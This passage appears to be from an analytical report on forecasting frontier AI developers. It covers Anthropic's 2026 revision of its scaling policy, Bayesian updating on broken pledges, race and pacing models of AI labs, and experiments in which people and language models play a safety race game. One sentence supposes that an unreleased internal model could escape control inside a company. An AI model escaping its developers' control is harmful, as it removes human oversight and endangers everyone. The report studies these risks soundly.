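Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its core promise was that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it couldn't do so in time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second widened this exception to include cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

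Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry. The company still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding.

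Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in its announcement. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. The policy adds that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Williams and Freund, the old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since this could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

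The change came around the time of a dispute between Anthropic and the US military, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* linked the two. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He argues that rigid promises can force a company into actions that turn out to be bad for safety. He notes that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

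The critics object mainly to that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its word. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes in the same discussion that he and others had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He also says that many staff could see early discussion of something like the new approach in January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

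A developer breaks a promise if it violates the terms while they are in force, and revises it if it openly changes the terms first. By this test Anthropic revised its pledge. It had reserved the right to do so, it published the new terms, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others continued, had not yet arisen. Someone who joined the company or stopped criticising it because of the pledge has lost the same protection as if Anthropic had broken it. But outsiders at least know that the protection is gone, which they would not have known after a secret breach. Zvi criticises Anthropic but thanks it for announcing the change in advance.

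A forecaster should therefore estimate both the chance that the promise will still be in force on the date in question and the chance that the developer will comply if it is. If these are 0.6 and 0.95, the chance that the developer will do what it originally promised is only 0.57, even though it almost never breaks a rule that is in force. Developers often revise their promises. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy in 32 months, although not every revision weakened it.

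The episode also shows why the cost of keeping a promise matters. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to introduce the safeguards for its current models on its own and at reasonable cost. It kept that part of the policy and withdrew the part likely to be far more expensive, as a selective developer would. Yet announcing the change and promising to report on internal models is closer to cooperative behaviour, and Williams and Freund prefer an honest revision to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. A forecaster could reasonably lose more confidence in Anthropic's future costly promises than in what it reports.

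### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can help when both sides want the same outcome, as when two drivers agree which side of the road to use. It reveals little when a dishonest sender would gain from sending the same message, as in the assurance game. An AI company's promise to be careful later is usually of this kind.

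A costly signal is an action that is worthwhile for one type of sender but not for another. Suppose that any developer gains 4 from being trusted. A cooperative developer loses 1 by giving an evaluator full access to its internal systems, mostly in staff time. An adversarial developer loses 6, because the evaluator would find what it is hiding. Giving access therefore leaves the cooperative developer with a net gain of 3 and the adversarial one with a net loss of 2, so only the cooperative one does it. If the evaluator instead gets a short test that the developer has designed, each type might lose only 1. Both would then agree to it, and the forecaster would learn nothing about which type she was dealing with.

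A sacrifice is therefore evidence that a developer is cooperative only if less cooperative developers would lose more, or gain less, by making it. OpenAI gave up revenue when it pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, but releasing the model could also have driven away customers and invited lawsuits, so a purely self-interested company might have pulled it too. A long pause would be stronger evidence if the model was safe enough to sell and rivals were catching up. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it took the risks seriously. Zvi has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

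Zvi also trusts a company that takes a stand now more than one that says it will take a stand later, and he credits Anthropic for its confrontation with the US Department of War. The same reasoning applies to the September 2026 pledges of embedded evaluators and to the White House accord. Signing required little of the companies, so a forecaster will learn more from what they do when compliance starts to harm their interests.

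### Updating after a broken pledge

Suppose the developer in the worked example promised to let an external evaluator test its next model before release. A rival then launched a better product, and the developer released its model without the test and told nobody. The forecaster estimates the probability of this behaviour, called its likelihood, as 0.1 for a cooperative developer, 0.4 for a selective one and 0.8 for an adversarial one. The cooperative figure is above zero because even a well-meaning company can make mistakes, and the adversarial figure is below one because a company that plans to mislead people later sometimes benefits from keeping a promise.

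Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with her earlier weights. She multiplies each weight by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the new weights add up to one:

| Type | Earlier weight | P(breaks pledge) | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Selective | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.26 | 1.00 |

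The total of 0.26 is the probability she would have given to the breach beforehand. She can use it as a rough check on her original weights. From the developer's record of keeping five promises out of six, she estimated that it keeps a promise with probability 0.7. That leaves a probability of 0.3 that it breaks one, which is close to 0.26.

She now puts the new weights into the earlier forecast and changes nothing else. The probability that the developer reaches the capability threshold is 0.23 × 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.7 = 0.61, up from 0.55. The probability that it reaches the threshold with outside confirmation falls from 0.37 to 0.26. If the date passes without confirmation, she should now put the chance that the capability exists at 47 per cent, whereas before the breach she would have put it at 29 per cent.

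The likelihoods are guesses, so she should see what happens if she changes them. The table below gives the figures for the three types in the order cooperative, selective, adversarial.

| Event | Likelihoods | New weights | P(reached) | P(confirmed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Breach, weak evidence | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.51, 0.34, 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Breach, moderate evidence | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
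| Breach, original estimate | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.23, 0.46, 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Breach, almost never by a cooperative developer | 0.01, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.03, 0.58, 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Pledge kept despite the rival | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Pledge openly revised | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.51, 0.43, 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Halving all three likelihoods would change nothing, because only the ratios between them matter. Across the four versions of the breach, the weight on a cooperative developer varies from 0.51 to 0.03, but the probability of reaching the threshold moves only from 0.56 to 0.64. That probability must lie between 0.5, the forecast for a developer that is certainly cooperative, and 0.7, the forecast for one that is certainly adversarial. The probability of confirmation could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.45. In this example, a developer's record therefore affects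 forecasts of what outsiders will be able to confirm much more than forecasts of what it will build.

The last row assumes that an adversarial developer would rather break a pledge quietly than revise it in public. An open revision then makes the selective type more probable and both the cooperative and adversarial types less probable, and the two forecasts hardly change.

If the developer breaks a second pledge, applying the same likelihoods again would raise the weight on the adversarial type from 0.31 to 0.54. That increase is justified only if the second breach is separate evidence. If the developer skipped both the evaluator's test and a promised safety report to release the same model early, both breaches may reflect a single decision, and the second should change the forecast much less.

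## Modelling a race in which speed costs safety

A developer's record shows how it behaved under past competitive pressure. If the pressure changes, for example because two new rivals catch up, a forecaster needs an account of how the developer will respond. Race models offer one, and can let each developer choose how much safety to give up for speed.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

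A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity could reflect how much of the market the winner takes rather than any dislike.

*μ* determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Abandoning all precautions always adds one point to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, differences in capability usually outweigh that point. If *μ* is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions if the strongest takes them all.

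### Solving the model

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the most capable team and the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level *s* only by choosing a level more than Δ below it. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. In equilibrium the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. The most capable team always wins, but it may have to accept a high risk of disaster to do so. If *e* is 1 and Δ is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

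Averaging over all possible leads gives the overall risk:

risk = 1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* is below *e*

risk = 1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) otherwise

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 0.42. With five teams and the other numbers unchanged, it is 1 − 2/6 + 1/192 = 0.67.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Both levels are capped at 1. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster in four settings.

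| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, and having fewer teams usually does. But having fewer teams can raise the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 4, for example, the risk is 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two.

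### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The first row of the table is the most surprising, because two ignorant teams run no risk of disaster while two well-informed ones run a 42 per cent risk. If an ignorant team that is taking every precaution lowers its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by only about 0.05, because capabilities are spread over a range of 2. The cut also adds a 0.1 risk of disaster in the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

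A well-informed runner-up doesn't have to gamble like this, because it knows exactly how large a cut in safety would put it in front. The leader knows this too, so it lowers its own safety to stay ahead. With these numbers, the gap is small enough to force the leader to do this in three-quarters of races. In the remaining quarter the leader is completely safe, but safety can't go any higher than that, so these races don't make up for the safety lost in the closer ones.

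This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Once the teams know all the capabilities, chance plays no further part, and a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. In real AI research, a company can be slightly ahead and still finish second. Knowing that a rival is close would then reveal less about who will win, so the temptation to cut safety should be weaker. The model also doesn't let the teams use what they learn to reach an agreement.

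The last row shows that more information doesn't always increase risk. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than capability, risk is lower if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own. Complete ignorance is still safest, but companies that publish their test results can hardly be in that position.

The information in this model is about capability. Information about precautions may have a different effect, because a developer that can see its rival taking care has more reason to trust it, as in the assurance game. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies publish how well their base models predict text, which is information about capability. Companies may be safer if they use these figures to coordinate their pace, but in this model they could become less careful if they only learn how close the race is. A forecaster therefore needs to know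 whether a disclosure comes with an agreement that uses it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model an agreement in which every firm promises, before the race, to donate a share *τ* of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a firm, because part of the prize goes to causes it values whoever wins. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), where *d* measures how little firms value the donations, from 0 (as much as their own profits) to 1 (not at all). If firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625, and the risk for two informed teams with *μ* at 2 falls from 42 to 28 per cent. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning each other's capabilities. This assumes that the winner pays, which is uncertain if its AI has made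 it powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### A race over many rounds

Teams in these models choose their safety level once. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the race lasts for many rounds, and players can react to what their rivals did in the previous round. (*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously.) A safe player gives up some payoff in every round and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe player avoids this loss and moves at a higher speed, *v*. The faster player receives a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end, and equally fast players share them. An unsafe player may also suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. The probability of this is *p* for a player that is always unsafe and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time.

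Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory. They simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, and occasionally try another at random, rather than calculate their best responses. A player can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the opponent's previous move.

If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe players each expect half the prize. Two unsafe players have the same expected share and reach the prize *v* times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Mutual safety therefore yields more per round if *v*(1 − *p*) is below 1, that is, if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*.

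Safe behaviour spreads through the population only if the risk is higher than that. Suppose a player is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent. A safe player gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one. It wins these prizes *v* times as fast and keeps them with probability 1 − *p*. Safe players do better on average only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

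When unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. If *p* lies between them, all players would be better off if everyone acted safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Above 0.78, safe behaviour spreads without outside help. Below 0.33, the players as a group do better by acting unsafely, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there could do more harm than good. However, they measure social welfare by the players' average payoff, so a forecaster concerned with harm to the public should not accept that warning as it stands.

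In a very long race, the benefits of each round outweigh the distant prize. With *p* at 0.6, unsafe players take over in a short race, but safe players and copiers take over in a long one. Someone who thinks developers expect the race to end in a year should therefore expect more corner-cutting than someone who thinks they expect it to last decades, even if the two agree about the danger.

### The 2026 version in numbers

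Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this model into a game for two people. In each round, safe development moves a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Each player earns 1 in a round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the game lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, or the two share it if they are level.

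A winner that was ever unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability is *p* if it was always unsafe and proportionally lower if it was unsafe only some of the time. A loser faces no such risk and keeps what it earned along the way.

For players who never change their behaviour, the expected totals are as follows.

| Player | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-unsafe rival |
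|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | (100 + 9 × 2.4)(1 − *p*) = 121.6(1 − *p*) | (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − *p*) = 68(1 − *p*) |

Mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 1 − 59/121.6 = 0.515. Mutual recklessness is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, so *p* can be at most 1 − 5.4/68 = 0.921.

When *p* is below 0.515, being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 0.132 and 0.515, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, because two safe players would earn more than two unsafe ones. Between 0.515 and 0.921, they are in an assurance game, with one equilibrium where both are safe and another where both are unsafe. Above 0.921, being safe is always better.

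The trust required for the safe equilibrium varies greatly within that middle range. Let *t* be the probability a player assigns to its rival being safe. Safety then has the higher expected payoff if 59*t* + 5.4(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(121.6*t* + 68(1 − *t*)). When *p* is 0.6, *t* must be above 0.68, but when *p* is 0.9, it only has to be above 0.03. Suppose the developer in the running example has a rival that shares the forecaster's original view of the developer and expects it to be safe only if it is cooperative. The rival's *t* is then 0.6, so the rival would cut corners if *p* were 0.6. If *p* were 0.9, the rival would stay safe even after the broken pledge had reduced *t* to 0.23.

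This picture changes once players can react to each other. A player who is unsafe in the first round and then copies its opponent gains half a step on an always-safe rival at the start and keeps that lead to the end. In a nine-round race with *p* at 0.9, its setback risk is only 10 per cent, and its expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59. Always being safe is therefore no longer an equilibrium strategy at any of the risk levels in the experiment.

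When Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival, one starting safe and the other unsafe, the only equilibria at risks of 0.1 and 0.6 involve players who are unsafe throughout. At 0.6, this addition removes the safe equilibrium without changing any payoffs. At 0.9, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. A player who does this against an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and so avoids the setback risk. A forecaster who uses an equilibrium as a prediction is therefore also predicting which strategies developers will consider.

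### How people played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the research website Prolific for their experiment, published in July 2026. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. Participants acted as companies, and each pair had a maximum setback risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They could see their rival's previous move, progress and accumulated risk. The winner's prize was worth £2.

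Neither of the two main predictions the researchers registered in advance was correct. They expected people to be safer at a risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but after the first round, participants chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both levels. In the 10 per cent condition, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent. They also expected an earlier gambling task to predict who would take more risks in the race, but it did not.

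*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding predictions from the evolutionary model, with standard settings that make players respond strongly to payoffs.

| Greatest setback risk | Unsafe choices predicted by the model | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The model poorly predicted how often people would be unsafe. A flat guess of 50 per cent would have been closer at every risk level. The model also predicted that unsafe behaviour would almost vanish as the risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent, but people's behaviour did not change. Fernández Domingos and Han can reproduce the general pattern by making the simulated players much noisier, but they chose that setting to fit results they already had.

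The rival's previous move was a better guide. In the fullest analysis, a player who had been safe in the previous round had about 80 per cent higher odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival had been unsafe in that round. The analysis was exploratory, but the effect was large and appeared in every version of the main regression that included the rival's previous move.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds of a player choosing unsafely were about a third higher for each step that player was behind. This result is narrowly statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, where the threshold is 0.05) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafely, by contrast, those further ahead were more likely to do so again. The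 researchers warn that none of these associations shows cause and effect.

People playing strangers for £2 are a poor proxy for the board of an AI company, which can hire analysts and has a reputation to protect, so companies might come closer to equilibrium than these players did. But the experiment favoured the theory in other ways, since everyone knew the rules, the payoffs and the exact risk. Equilibrium still predicted levels of behaviour poorly, so forecasters should trust it mainly to identify which changes in incentives could matter. To estimate what developers will do next, they should give more weight to evidence about how developers have reacted to each other's recent moves.

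### Language models in place of people

A cheaper way to forecast a race is to have AI language models play the developers. Pham and colleagues, including both researchers behind the human experiment, tried this in August 2026. They gave seven models the same two-player game and compared 420 records of their play with 340 from people. They also used five facts about the game to predict a player's next move, and measured how much of the predictive weight fell on the opponent's last move.

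| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 | Weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, had an unsafe rate between those of the other two Gemini models. A forecaster could therefore get almost any answer by choosing a different model. Matching the human average doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.4-nano was almost exactly as unsafe as people were but responded little to its opponent. The figure of 43 per cent for Claude Opus 5 is also misleading. The model was unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its opponent's last move mostly indicated the risk level.

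The models were also much less varied than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Running one model a thousand times would produce a large sample with little of the variety seen in people, which matters for forecasts of rare behaviour, such as one company breaking an agreement that all the others keep.

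Telling a model to play as a risk-seeking executive rather than a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. If a forecaster describes a company's chief executive as reckless and the simulated company races, the result mostly reflects that description.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed with the story around the game. It never played unsafely when the story was about technology companies, but did so up to about 33 per cent of the time in other stories with identical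 rules. More capable models may well understand the game better, but a plausible sequence of moves doesn't show that they do. Before using simulated players in a forecast, a researcher should test their comprehension, reword the game, and check that they react to rivals as people or companies do.

### How many firms, and with what resources

Race models can still help us ask what would happen if the structure of the industry changed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

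If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the industry then moves faster and that AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. A forecaster who learns that a large developer has split into two should therefore expect earlier AGI and less safety work, even if the total amount of computing hardware hasn't grown.

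The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for the firms. They still race above that number. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

An invented example shows how staying in a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose five equal firms are racing, successful AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 60 per cent, each firm's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −52. If one firm withdraws and this lowers the risk only to 58 per cent, that firm's expected payoff is −58. It therefore stays in, although all five would prefer that nobody raced. *Strategic Preemption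 Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region" with a different kind of model. The agreement is only limited support for the result, because both models assume that the winner takes a huge prize and that everyone shares the disaster.

The effect of resources on safety also depends on the number of firms. Giving every firm more computing power, for example, always makes AGI arrive sooner in expectation. Above the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that below that number, the extra computing power makes AGI safer. With less competition and more to lose, firms put enough of it into safety to outweigh the extra speed.

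A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk per AGI project in a concentrated industry, even as it delays AGI. The delay might still be worth it if governments or safety researchers used the time well. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Whether the real industry is above or below the critical number is an empirical question that can't be answered by counting companies alone, because the cutoff depends on the size of the prize and the dangers.

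In this model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals respond by slowing down, and all of them can end up better off. Rules that apply to every firm can have the same effect, so a firm may ask for regulation out of self-interest. Such a request is therefore weak evidence that a developer is cooperative.

Fernández Domingos and Han cite work on races between states by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), among other studies of how uncertainty and information can encourage risky deployment or too little investment in safety. States and companies may know very different amounts about their rivals, so a forecaster who applies a result from one setting to the other should first check what the players in the model know about each other.

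## Modelling when competing developers slow down

A developer that is racing may want to slow down if it expects its rivals to do the same. Two economic models of this choice, both from autumn 2026, differ on whether a slowdown could last without a law.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, measured in years of full-speed work. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1, as alignment research and institutions improve. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, the probability per year of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Otherwise there is no risk. Pausing above the threshold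 doesn't remove the risk at once, because the existing model stays dangerous until the threshold rises to its level of capability.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, *β*, as its rival's capability rises. If *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.04, a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by about 10 per cent and cuts its rival's by about 4 per cent.

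Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold, then stay at it by moving at speed *g*. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, unless they are so far ahead that the wait isn't worthwhile. If one firm is behind the other, it races to catch up, and the leader makes its best response, which may be to wait.

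Suppose the firms start level on the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant *λ*. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) without risk. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, but a disaster could end them at any time, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With a discount rate of *r*, each firm's future profits are worth the following multiples of its current annual profit:

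pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing = 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). With *g* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.10, this boundary is 0.03 a year. At a hazard of 0.05, pacing is worth 1/0.07 = 14.3 and racing is worth 1/0.09 = 11.1.

### Three regions

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer, but not whether either outcome is stable. To determine stability, Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria. These are Nash equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, and which would still be equilibria if the race started from any other position.

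| Hazard | In the example | Profiles that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.03 | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | 0.03 to 0.05 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 0.05 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as the boundary for the value comparison, because a firm that races from the threshold gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. If joint racing is worth more than pacing, the firm will not keep any promise to pace.

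The upper cutoff comes from the case where a leader on the threshold faces a rival that will always race. If the leader slows to speed *g* for a while, it loses growth of (1 − *g*)*α* but avoids the hazard *λ*, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. When both firms slow down, each also gains (1 − *g*)*β* from its rival's slower progress, so slowing down is worthwhile at a smaller hazard.

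At a hazard of 0.05, which is exactly the upper cutoff, racing is still an equilibrium, although it is worth 22 per cent less to each firm than pacing. As in the assurance game, a forecaster who knew every payoff in the middle region would still need to know what the firms expect of each other.

If safety research advances faster, firms give up less by waiting for it. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 0.03 and 0.05 to 0.012 and 0.02, so a hazard of 0.05 rules out the racing profile. For a hazard that grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. More patient firms are then more likely to pace, because they care more about the greater danger later in the race.

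Whether the firms slow down also depends on how far they have already gone. Suppose they are level but above the threshold, with a hazard of 0.05. They would have to pause until safety caught up, earning no growth and still running the risk. In the example, this is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 3.6 years, so the firms must be less than 1.8 years of full-speed work above the threshold. Beyond that point they keep racing even under the pacing profile. A forecast that firms will slow down "when the danger becomes obvious" therefore depends on whether pausing will still be worthwhile for them by then.

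Firms can also base their decisions on the whole history of the race. For example, each firm can pace until either one races, and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The threat doesn't make permanent pacing possible at lower hazards.

Below the lower cutoff, the paper proves that constant racing is the only possible outcome from a level start on the threshold, but only if *r* + *λ* exceeds (*α*² + *β*²)/(*α* − *β*). In the example with a hazard of 0.02, *r* + *λ* is 0.12 and the fraction is 0.19, so the proof doesn't rule out temporary restraint.

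### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

The threat to race works only if a firm can see that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms whose models stay hidden for a fixed time *L* before release. A firm that secretly moves to full speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its pacing rival can react. If the rival then races as well, the lead remains, and the first firm earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

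Below the lower cutoff, joint pacing fails however short the lag. At or above the upper cutoff, it can be an equilibrium however long the lag. Between the cutoffs there is a longest lag that pacing can survive. Their formula gives these limits for the example:

| Hazard a year | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.031 | 9 months |
| 0.035 | 4 years |
| 0.040 | 9 years |

Secrecy is therefore most damaging when firms only slightly prefer pacing. The figures would change with other values of *α* and *β*, but the longest lag always shrinks to zero as the hazard approaches the lower cutoff.

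Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing progress before release. Knowing a rival's capability often increased the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use this information to detect a breach and respond.

The analysis of hidden models assumes that a model causes no risk until its release, but a developer might use an unreleased model to write its code and run its experiments. If such a model could escape control inside the company, secret racing would endanger everyone before the rival knew about it.

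The main model also assumes that firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society. The model's assumption that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies is more doubtful. Real companies could sincerely disagree about whether the frontier has passed it, and one company could interpret the other's caution as weakness or its confidence as cheating.

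### A race for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Three labs each choose a research share, the fraction of their computing power that goes into capability research, and keep it constant throughout the period. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent and customers get the rest. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

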